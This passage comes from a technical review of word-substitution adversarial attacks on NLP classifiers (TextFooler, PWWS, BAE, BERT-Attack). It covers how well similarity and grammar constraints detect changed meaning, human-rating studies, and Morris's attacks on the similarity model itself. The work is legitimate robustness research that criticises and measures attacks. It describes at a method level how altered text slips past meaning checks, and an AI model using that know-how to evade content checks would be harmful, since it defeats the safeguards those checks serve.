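Morris and colleagues also tested whether training on the altered texts makes a classifier harder to fool. They attacked all 9,595 sentences in MR's training set with TextFooler, which produced 7,382 altered sentences, and with TextFooler-Adjusted, which produced 825. They then added each set to the original data and trained BERT on the combined data for ten passes, repeating this with five random starting points.

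Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while training on those from TextFooler-Adjusted slightly raised it. This fits the ratings, since a sentence that now mocks a film but is still labeled "positive" gives the classifier a wrong label to learn from. But TextFooler also contributed nine times as many examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their quality from that of their quantity. A fairer comparison would have used 825 examples from each attack.

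Neither set made the classifier noticeably harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had found the same with their examples, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement. Robustness varied considerably between the five starting points and from one pass to the next, so Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and seen a gain by chance.

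### An average of 4 and the texts behind it

Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text preserves meaning if its raters give it an average score of at least 4. However, they chose the sentence threshold using the average over a whole batch, which can reach 4 even when many of the texts score lower. For example, if 80 texts each score 4.5 and 20 each score 2, the batch averages 4, even though raters thought a fifth of the texts had changed in meaning.

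The paper doesn't report how many of TextFooler-Adjusted's texts fell below 4. The raters also didn't agree closely. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of 5.6 of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a text, compared with 5.1 in the first study. The average ratings are good evidence that TextFooler-Adjusted preserves meaning better than TextFooler, but they don't guarantee that any particular text keeps its meaning.

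The missing share also makes it hard to say which attack finds more real errors. On MR, TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of the texts and TextFooler-Adjusted on 10.6%. If more than about one in eight of TextFooler's successes had preserved the meaning, it would have found more valid examples in total, along with many invalid ones. Hauser and colleagues later ran a human study on other datasets and estimated a much lower share.

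### Valid changes that the strict thresholds reject

Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 discard lower-scoring changes that their raters had accepted. They agree that higher-scoring changes are more likely to be valid, but the valid ones don't all lie above a single cut-off. Raising the thresholds brings the specification of allowed texts closer to being sound but makes it less complete.

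One of the ten random examples shows how this happens. The original ends "otherwise, this could be a passable date film", and TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable". The review is still lukewarm, yet BERT went from 99.1% confident that it was negative to 86.6% confident that it was positive. That looks like a real error, but TextFooler-Adjusted failed to find any valid change to the same sentence. In the paper's opening example of a change it did find, TextFooler-Adjusted replaced "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT switched from negative to positive.

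The low success rates are only limited evidence that the classifiers are robust. Morris and colleagues write that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when only changes that preserve meaning and grammar count. The word "current" matters because the test covers only substitutions that come from a list of 50 neighbours per word and pass the strict thresholds. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's robustness to careful paraphrases remains unknown, and that some attack scenarios may call for looser constraints.

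Others have tried to avoid choosing between loose and strict thresholds. *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator* (2024) argues against using one constant threshold for all words and introduces SSCAE, an attack that adjusts the threshold for each important word. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) blame the encoders, which tend to give opposites similar vectors.

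### Which encoder 0.98 belongs to

A similarity threshold is meaningful only for the encoder used to calibrate it. Morris and colleagues write in the paper's appendix that they found the 0.98 threshold using a BERT sentence encoder, trained first on entailment data and then on sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity. The caption of the accompanying graph also names BERT. They had good reason to prefer BERT to USE, since a BERT model trained for similarity had reached a correlation of 0.87 with human scores on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.78 for USE.

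But in the notes to their code repository, Morris and colleagues describe the same survey as a search for the best USE similarity and call the result a "USE cosine similarity threshold of 0.98". Chiang and Lee also list it as a USE threshold. The paper and the repository notes can't both be right, and anyone who cites 0.98 as a human-calibrated threshold for USE is relying on the repository's description over the paper's.

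The removal test weakly supports the paper. With the word test removed, TextFooler-Adjusted still succeeded on 74.6% of Yelp reviews at a sentence threshold of 0.98. Hauser and colleagues compared each text with the original, required a USE cosine of only 0.88, and found 49.2% success on Yelp. A USE threshold of 0.98 applied in the same way should have blocked far more attacks, because it allows an angle of 11 degrees instead of 28. The comparison is rough, since the reviews differed in length and Hauser and colleagues kept a word threshold of 0.5. Encoding a whole review at once, or comparing it with the previous version, could also explain the higher rate.

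If the calibration used BERT, then 0.98 on USE is another threshold not based on human ratings, and it could be stricter or looser than intended. Herel and colleagues chose 0.95 for their own encoder and described this as similar to the thresholds of Morris and colleagues, but because the encoders differ, similar numbers are weak evidence that the thresholds are equally strict.

TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends that researchers derive their thresholds from human evaluation, and this advice holds whichever encoder was used. The library's standard version of TextFooler still keeps the old settings, because its purpose is to reproduce the published attack. Anyone who wants the stricter version has to load it from the separate repository.

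## Do the constraints detect changed meaning? Tests of encoders, word vectors and grammar checkers

The human ratings of TextFooler and TextFooler-Adjusted were of texts that had passed several constraints at once, so they don't show what each constraint detects on its own. Chiang and Lee tested the constraints separately. They used WordNet to sort replacement words into good and bad ones, then checked whether word vectors, a sentence encoder and LanguageTool could distinguish them. If a constraint gives good and bad replacements the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

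### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee worked with a public collection of attacks on BERT, which another team had produced with TextAttack from the 7,600 news stories in AG News's test set. For each word that an attack had changed, a program picked the WordNet sense that the word had in the story. Chiang and Lee then sorted replacements into five groups:

- right-sense synonyms, which WordNet lists under that sense;
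- wrong-sense synonyms, which it lists only under another sense of the word;
- related forms of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend";
- antonyms;
- all other words.

They count only the first group as valid. Related forms keep most of the meaning but usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

Although PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements it made in 4,140 successful attacks were right-sense synonyms, and 75.4% were wrong-sense ones. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the same words, 16.2% and 73.2%.) Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem by replacing "recommend" with "urge". In actual attacks, PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage" in a story about a poisoned politician. It also turned the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" into "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", and "A company"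 into "amp company", apparently because "A" can stand for ampere.

The other attacks don't start from a list of synonyms. To see what they choose from, Chiang and Lee took each word that TextFooler had changed and collected 30 candidates by each of three methods. This table gives the average number of candidates in each group:

| Source of 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Related forms | Antonyms | Others |
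|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Leaving the original word visible instead of masking it brings BERT's candidates closer to that word, as BERT-Attack argued. But it also produces more antonyms, and with either method there are almost as many antonyms as synonyms for the right sense of the word.

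Many of the "others" are clearly bad replacements. For "private" in a headline about a private space team, the candidates from the counter-fitted vectors included "soldier", "undercover" and "deprived", and those from masked BERT included "google" and "baltimore". TextFooler ultimately changed the headline to "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

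Still, WordNet is an imperfect standard, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the "others". For "sets" in "Team Sets Launch Date", BERT's suggestions included "announces", which isn't a synonym of "sets" but would work well in the headline. WordNet also divides senses finely, so a word listed under a neighbouring sense can sometimes fit, and the program that picked the senses must have made mistakes. Even a synonym for the right sense can be wrong in context. The counts therefore show only roughly how many replacements are valid, and they cover only English.

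The appendix also counts the replacements in the finished texts:

| Attack on BERT, AG News | Words replaced | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Related forms | Antonyms | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 26,600 | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler-Adjusted | 1,227 | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

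The proportions were similar when the attacks targeted three other classifiers, and when TextFooler attacked BERT on two sets of film reviews.

TextFooler's row shows almost exactly the same mix of words as its list of candidates, so the constraints and the search together left the quality of the replacements about the same. Of the 30 counter-fitted neighbours on that list, 0.7% were right-sense synonyms, 5.2% were related forms and 90.7% were others. If the constraints removed bad candidates more often than good ones, the share of right-sense synonyms should have risen, though the search may have cancelled some of that effect because it prefers the words that do most damage.

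### Word vectors detect antonyms but not wrong senses

Chiang and Lee next tested whether the cosine between counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement. Precision is the share of words above the threshold that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over all thresholds, measures how well the cosine separates the two kinds of word, and an area of 1 means perfect separation.

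| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Related forms | 0.433 |

Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for guessing. This is correct if there are as many good words as bad ones, but guessing scores lower when most words are bad. The ranking of the results is therefore more reliable than their distance from 0.5.

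The near-perfect score on antonyms is good evidence that counter-fitting moved their vectors apart as intended. It also explains why the counter-fitted candidates contained no antonyms. The poor score on wrong-sense synonyms was to be expected, because each word has a single vector for all its senses.

The score on related forms is the most damaging for strict thresholds. Suppose an attacker wants to replace "sets" in "the team sets a date", and the candidates have these invented cosines:

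| Candidate | Cosine to "sets" | Fits the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| set | 0.95 | No |
| setting | 0.90 | No |
| defines | 0.80 | Yes |
| fixes | 0.70 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.75 accepts three words, but only "defines" fits, so precision is one third and recall is one half. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes "defines" and leaves only the two ungrammatical forms. Part-of-speech matching won't help if the tagger labels all four words as verbs.

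### Antonyms and synonyms get similar sentence scores

A sentence encoder takes context into account, so it could in principle detect the wrong senses that word vectors miss. To test this, Chiang and Lee randomly ordered the positions where TextFooler had changed a story. They then replaced the words at those positions one at a time, up to ten, drawing every new word from a single group. After each replacement, they used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to compare the 15 words around the latest change with the same passage in the original.

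The average similarity fell as more words were replaced, but it depended little on what the new words meant. Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms lowered it equally, and antonyms lowered it by about as much. Even with random frequent words, the average stayed roughly above 0.80. Related forms kept the highest similarity.

The passages with random words averaged 0.80, but TextFooler's actual threshold is a cosine of 0.878, so it would reject many of them if it compared them with the original. Chiang and Lee's plots of individual scores are stronger evidence than this average. After one replacement and after eight, the scores for valid and invalid changes overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them. Comparing whole stories instead of 15-word windows raised the scores further but didn't separate the two groups any better.

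They repeated the experiment with four other encoders. Two of these, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa models trained on sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity, distinguished antonyms from synonyms better than USE on average. The DistilBERT model, which is the kind A2T uses, still couldn't distinguish right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms very well. The other two were all-MiniLM-L12-v2, trained on a billion text pairs, and all-mpnet-base-v2, then the highest-ranked encoder in a widely used software library. Neither was good enough to filter out invalid replacements, so a high ranking is a poor reason to choose an encoder as a constraint.

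### LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms

If strict thresholds favour "set" over "defines", a grammar checker has to catch the resulting error. Chiang and Lee selected 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool found no errors, and corrupted their verbs by a fixed rule. The rule changed third-person singular forms such as "plans" to "plan", past forms such as "won" to "winning", and all other forms to the third-person singular. One text then read "IBM to hires even more new workers".

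The rule corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors. Even if each reported error corresponds to a different corrupted verb, LanguageTool caught only about 22% of those verbs. It found no errors in the three corrupted texts that the paper prints, including the one about IBM.

If LanguageTool misses a single wrong verb form nearly four times in five, an attack that tries several forms will usually find one that passes the check.

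TextFooler-Adjusted, the attack with human-calibrated thresholds and a LanguageTool check, shows these weaknesses together. Its share of right-sense synonyms was 4.3%, up from 0.8% for TextFooler, but its share of related forms was 43.2%, up from 5.0%. In one altered story, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". Both changes replace a noun with a verb, which the attack's part-of-speech rule permits. Some related forms are less disruptive, such as "export taxation subsidies" for "export tax subsidies", which is clumsy but grammatical.

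This example shows that TextFooler-Adjusted introduces grammatical errors, despite the reported rate of 0%. It doesn't contradict the human ratings, because the intended word is obvious, and a rater asked only whether "marketed" preserves the meaning may well say yes. The classifier's answer is still wrong, because the story's topic hasn't changed.

### Attacking the similarity measure directly

Chiang and Lee chose their replacements without trying to fool the encoder. Morris (2020) had already tried to do that in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. He notes that an attack involves two models, the classifier F and the similarity model S. Researchers had counted it as an error by F when an altered text passed S and changed F's answer, but if S has accepted a text with a different meaning, F's new answer may be correct. Morris calls a text a first-order adversarial example if S correctly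 accepts it and it fools F, and a second-order example if it fools S, regardless of F's output.

In his entailment example, the premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down". Replacing two words with antonyms gives "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly switches from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the USE similarity is 0.93, so a typical attack would count this as a success.

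To find such texts automatically, Morris reversed the usual attack. It replaces words with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds when

S(x, x′) ≥ ε and at least γ words differ between x and x′.

He set γ to 3. The attack never changes a stopword, and never changes the same word twice. It rejects a replacement if the language model GPT-2 gives it a log-probability more than 2 below that of the original word. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising partial versions at each step instead of only the best one.

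Requiring three antonyms is meant to ensure that the meaning changes. It usually does, but the reversals can partly cancel each other. In one of the paper's examples, a film that "may please those who love" noisy soundtracks becomes one that "may displease those who hate" them. Those two claims are compatible, although a third change, from "young" fans to "old", does alter the review.

#### The robustness curve and its summary score

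To compare similarity models with different scales, Morris ran two attacks at many values of ε. One was the antonym attack on S. The other was an ordinary attack that replaced words with WordNet synonyms to fool a classifier, with S as a constraint. He plotted the ordinary attack's success rate at each ε against the antonym attack's, with the antonym attack on the horizontal axis, and called the result the constraint robustness curve. A good constraint allows many first-order examples before it allows many second-order ones, so its curve rises steeply at first.

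The summary score, which Morris calls the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic (ACCS), is the area under this curve divided by the largest area possible:

ACCS = area / (highest first-order rate × highest second-order rate).

In his worked example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so ACCS = 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5.

Morris compared USE with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with words in the other by comparing their BERT vectors. He used 100 texts from each of three datasets, with three classifiers per dataset. Each range below covers the three classifiers. SST-2 is another collection of film-review sentences.

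| Dataset | ACCS of BERTScore | ACCS of USE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.57–0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.29–0.41 | 0.42–0.51 |
| MR (sentiment) | 0.38–0.45 | 0.38–0.47 |

USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, though in one the scores were 0.383 and 0.382. Morris concludes in the abstract that USE is effective as a constraint and BERTScore nearly useless. That conclusion is too strong for these scores, and he is more cautious in the discussion, where he notes that neither did especially well.

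The answer also depends on what counts as a bad score. A constraint that admitted both kinds of example at the same rate would have a straight diagonal curve and an ACCS of 0.5, although Morris writes that a naive constraint would get 0. Judged against 0.5, USE is useful on entailment, but on film reviews it beats that score in only one of six cases.

#### Are second-order examples rare?

Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold. He concludes that similarity models can be fooled, but less easily than other language models, so most of the examples that attacks find may be real errors by the classifier.

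The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because the antonym attack must change at least three words, whereas the ordinary attack can succeed by changing one. Many short sentences don't contain three words with suitable antonyms, so the antonym attack can fail on them however weak the encoder is. A measure that only counted changed words would also accept the ordinary attack's texts more often than the antonym attack's, and so get a good ACCS without measuring meaning.

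Second, Morris counted every success of the ordinary attack as a first-order example. Like PWWS, that attack took its synonyms from WordNet without checking the sense. If most of its replacements also had the wrong sense, many of its successes were not classifier errors.

Morris cites human ratings of TextFooler and the genetic attack as support, and summarises them as showing that the attacks preserve meaning about 65% of the time. That figure seems to come from dividing TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 by the maximum of 5, but an average rating doesn't measure how often the attacks preserve meaning.

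In a simpler test in the appendix, Morris scored pairs of sentences with both models and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Sentence pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| PAWS, pairs that share most of their words | 0.608 | 0.662 |
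| SNLI sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

USE does well on ordinary paraphrases, but its score falls close to chance when the sentences share most of their words. Morris built the last set by replacing 10% to 50% of the words in 1,000 sentences, so those pairs closely resemble the candidates in a real attack. BERTScore beat USE on these pairs despite its lower ACCS. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones.

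### Why opposites get similar vectors

Opposites appear in similar contexts, which partly explains why encoders, like vectors for single words, can miss changes in meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason encoders are insensitive to both negation and antonyms. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), later studies have found the same limitation in transformer models, even those trained on large collections of matching texts.

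Training on whole sentences could correct this, but only if it includes enough pairs that share most of their words and differ in meaning. Chiang and Lee note that most encoders never learn to separate such pairs. USE's training data included some contradictory sentences, but they were only one part of it. Random sentences about different subjects usually share few words, so an encoder can do well on most training pairs by measuring shared words and topic.

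Word overlap also makes small edits hard to detect, because when an attack changes one word in a 15-word passage, the 14 unchanged words keep the two vectors close. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, suspect this effect in newer models too. They had a language model write sentences built around 1,200 words, then make a variant of each with a synonym, an antonym or a negation. They expected the angle between the vectors to widen when the meaning was reversed, but none of the models they tested, including large language models, showed this increase.

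An encoder's vector may contain information about a negation that the cosine mostly discards. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that match captions with images, and compared each concept's vector with the vector for "not" plus that concept. Adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For two vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.31 still gives a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

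### Do newer embedding models do better?

Some constraints detect changed meaning, but others still miss it. *Sentence Smith* provides the clearest comparison. In it, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 sentence encoders (usually called embedding models in recent papers). They converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element, and generated a new sentence from the result. They kept only the new sentences that a separate model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. Two annotators checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases.

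Each encoder then had to score a real paraphrase above the altered sentence. For example, "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" should be closer to "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it" than to a version with "don't need". Across all models, this is how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase:

| Change to the sentence | Encoder misled |
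|---|---|
| Word replaced with an antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation added | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Word replaced with a more general one | 8.7% |

The models' scores varied widely on paraphrases that shared few words with the original. On a measure that combines this test with the AUC, the best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80 and the weakest scored 0.34. A smaller model that imitates a multilingual version of USE scored 0.44 and ranked 26th of 29 overall. General leaderboards don't show these differences well. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the standard benchmark, MTEB, leans towards tasks such as retrieval and classification. Li, Michail and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.54, between MTEB's ranking and their own.

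An encoder can still fail badly on individual pairs of sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about research grants that differ only in having "may be available" or "may very well be available". SONAR, a recent encoder, gave them a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

#### Holding word overlap constant

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) argues that many tests exaggerate the problem. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words. A test that compares natural reversals with natural restatements therefore cannot separate the effect of meaning from that of word overlap. When Frias ran such a comparison on nine encoder set-ups and two tasks, the AUC was 0 in 13 of the 18 cases, meaning that every reversal scored higher than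 every faithful restatement.

He then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words with the original. The two strongest encoders now reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, though several others remained near chance. This comparison is more relevant to synonym substitution attacks, because replacing a word with a synonym or an antonym leaves the same number of words unchanged. The comparison in *Sentence Smith* is harder, since its paraphrases share fewer words with the original than its altered sentences do. But Chiang and Lee's experiment on USE held the number and position of the changes constant, so word overlap can't explain why antonyms scored like synonyms there.

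Even a good AUC doesn't give you a usable threshold. In Frias's tests, the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine between pairs with high and low word overlap. He also examined a working program that used a cosine threshold of 0.60 to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. It approved all 56 rewrites that had changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.9608.

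These results need confirmation. Frias works alone at a company, built his test sets with a language model, and used only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and word overlap. Many of the encoders in his study and in *Sentence Smith* predate 2025, so neither provides much evidence about the newest ones.

In the program he examined, the scores were least informative when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, not when a sentence was negated. TextFooler changed a quantity in the story about the private space team, turning a prize of 10 million dollars into one of 10 billion.

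## What human readers make of texts that pass the constraints

A constraint that misses many bad replacements might still do little harm if most of an attack's candidates were good. Several teams tested this by asking people to judge the finished output. The share judged acceptable ranged from about 1% to nearly 90%, depending on the attack and the study. Much of this variation arises because some teams asked whether a change preserved the meaning, while others asked only for the text's label.

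### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser and colleagues ran TextAttack's versions of four attacks against BERT, on AG News and on short Yelp reviews. Crowd workers rated individual word replacements instead of whole texts. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 replacements in an 11-word passage with the changed word highlighted. They rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 4 as neutral and 5 as "somewhat agree".

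| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

Every average rating is below neutral. The average for PWWS was more than a point lower when workers could see the context. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of PWWS's replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word, an error that readers can detect only in context.

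BAE came last although its sentence threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.936, is far stricter than the 0.2 in this version of BERT-Attack. One likely reason is that BAE hides the original word from BERT, so the candidates may be unrelated to it. BAE's replacements were also very rare words, with a median of 4 occurrences in the training set's 120,000 news stories, compared with 344 for BERT-Attack. The instructions warned workers that some of the "words" were fragments.

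### From single words to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to estimate how many whole attacks were valid. They counted an attack as valid if every replacement in it would get an average rating of at least 5. If q is the share of replacements that reach this rating, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

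For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two changed words, 1.4% (0.24³) with three, and less than one in a million with ten. Averaged over the numbers of words the attacks actually changed, the estimated chance is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning is based on these averages.

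The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is more likely to be too generous than too harsh, for two reasons. Readers are probably less willing to accept a passage with several changes, even if each would pass on its own. Also, every attack except PWWS picks its last replacement to keep the sentence as similar as possible, so the last change tends to be milder than the others.

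The first reason is plausible. The second holds for long attacks, because if the last word is better than average, the earlier ones must be worse, and a single bad word makes the attack invalid. But when an attack changes only one word, that word is also the last replacement, so the attack's chance of being valid should be higher than 24%. These short attacks matter most because they make up nearly all the valid ones. In a larger set of TextFooler attacks that the team generated for training, 26% of those on Yelp and 11% of those on AG News changed only one or two words.

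The argument also doesn't account for some texts being easier to alter well than others. Suppose that 48% of replacements are acceptable in half the texts and none are in the other half. The average is still 24%, but now 5.5% of three-word attacks are valid, four times as many as the formula predicts. And with only 100 rated words, TextFooler's true share of acceptable replacements could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. The 4% is therefore a rough figure, but acceptable replacements would have to be implausibly concentrated in certain texts for most of TextFooler's attacks to be valid by this standard.

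The standard itself is demanding, because one rejected word in a 44-word news story fails the whole story.

### Adding a word-vector threshold to the other attacks

TextFooler is the only one of the four attacks that requires a minimum cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of the original word and its replacement. Hauser and colleagues added its threshold of 0.5 to the other three attacks and reran them.

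| Attack | AG News, without threshold | AG News, with threshold | Yelp, without threshold | Yelp, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

This test is lenient, yet most of the successful attacks had depended on words that fail it. Nobody rated the texts that passed, but they probably include many bad ones, because TextFooler already meets the same threshold and readers accepted only 24% of its replacements.

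Across the 400 replacements that workers rated in context, the chance of acceptance rose clearly with both the word cosine and the USE score. This may be compatible with Chiang and Lee's finding that USE scores synonyms and antonyms about the same, because many of the 400 words were wildly unsuitable, and such words are easier to detect than an antonym or a synonym of the wrong sense. The word cosine and USE score may also rise together, so the link between USE and acceptance could reflect what the word vectors detect. Hauser and colleagues warn that their analysis doesn't separate the two.

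The correlation also doesn't make a high USE threshold a reliable test of validity. An attack takes the candidates that pass the threshold and searches them for one that fools the classifier. Readers accepted only 3% of the replacements that BAE found this way.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest study of this kind, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used TextAttack to run nine attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, and showed the results to 378 people. About half came through a paid survey site and the rest through the researchers' own channels. Of the 378, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers. The pool held over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words.

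Each participant saw nine altered texts, one from each attack. Five appeared on their own, mixed with five unrelated originals. The participant labelled each of these ten texts as positive or negative and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The other four altered texts appeared beside their originals. The participant rated whether each one preserved the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") through "somehow" and "almost" to 4 ("yes"), and said whether it added grammatical errors.

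FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack. PSO takes its candidate words from HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Given the expected label | Judged computer-altered | Errors added | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
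| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | BERT, word masked | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, word masked | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |
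| All altered texts | | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| Originals | | 88.8% | 21.4% | — | — |

The paper's introduction states that readers would put 28% of altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks lowered agreement by 17 percentage points. If readers make mistakes at the same rate on altered texts, and each alteration either keeps the sentiment or reverses it, then the attacks reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the texts.

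Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately spread their sample across texts with few and many changed words, so the averages don't describe what each attack normally produces. Up to 40% of the words in a text were changed, or 20% for FGA and IGA, which have that limit built in. The share of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the expected label. A higher share did make readers more suspicious of the texts and lower their ratings for meaning, so the 20% limit may partly explain FGA and IGA's good scores for meaning.

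Participants who knew how many words an attack had changed identified 52% of the changed words. Some of that success would be expected by chance, because random guessing in a text with 40% of its words changed would find about 40% of them.

LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers thought that 40.6% contained new ones. The paper also reports, as a surprise, that readers noticed more errors in texts they took for human writing. The researchers may have mistakenly counted "yes" answers to "Does the text respect grammar rules?" as reports of errors, which would explain this result. It would also explain why, in the published results, BERT-Attack has the fewest errors of any attack when readers see its texts alone but the most when they see them beside the originals, while CLARE has the most alone and the fewest beside the originals. The table above uses only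 the question about added errors, which doesn't have this problem.

### How a text can lose its meaning and keep its label

About 96% of TextFooler's attacks are invalid in the first study, and 86% keep the label in the second. Both can be true. Suppose an attack changes "The service was slow and the fish was cold" to "The service was sluggish and the fish was frozen". A rater would probably accept "sluggish" but reject "frozen", since cold fish and frozen fish are different complaints. One rejected word is enough for Hauser and colleagues to count the attack as invalid, but anyone asked for the sentiment would still answer "negative".

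The survey found the same contrast within a single group of readers, who gave TextFooler's texts the expected label almost as often as the originals but rated how well they preserved the meaning at 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" preserved. The two studies also differ in their datasets and in whether readers judged single words or whole texts, but asking about meaning instead of labels would produce a large gap by itself.

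Both sets of ratings contradict the claim that TextFooler produces paraphrases. To expose an error in a sentiment classifier, however, an altered review only has to keep its original sentiment label, and short reviews usually do. The title of the paper by Hauser and colleagues, *BERT is Robust!*, is therefore too strong for sentiment, at least for BERT as normally trained.

Their own defence depends on word swaps leaving a text's correct label unchanged. They trained BERT on texts in which they had randomly swapped up to 40% of the words for counter-fitted neighbours. To classify a new text, they made eight such altered copies and added up the model's outputs. On AG News, this cut TextFooler's success from 85.0% to 3.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than one point. They counted the defence as working when it restored the classifier's original answer, which is the right answer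 only if the altered text still belongs to its original class. If it does, the undefended BERT had made a real mistake. They acknowledge that they didn't test attacks that target the classifier and the defence together.

### Word vectors did better than sentence encoders

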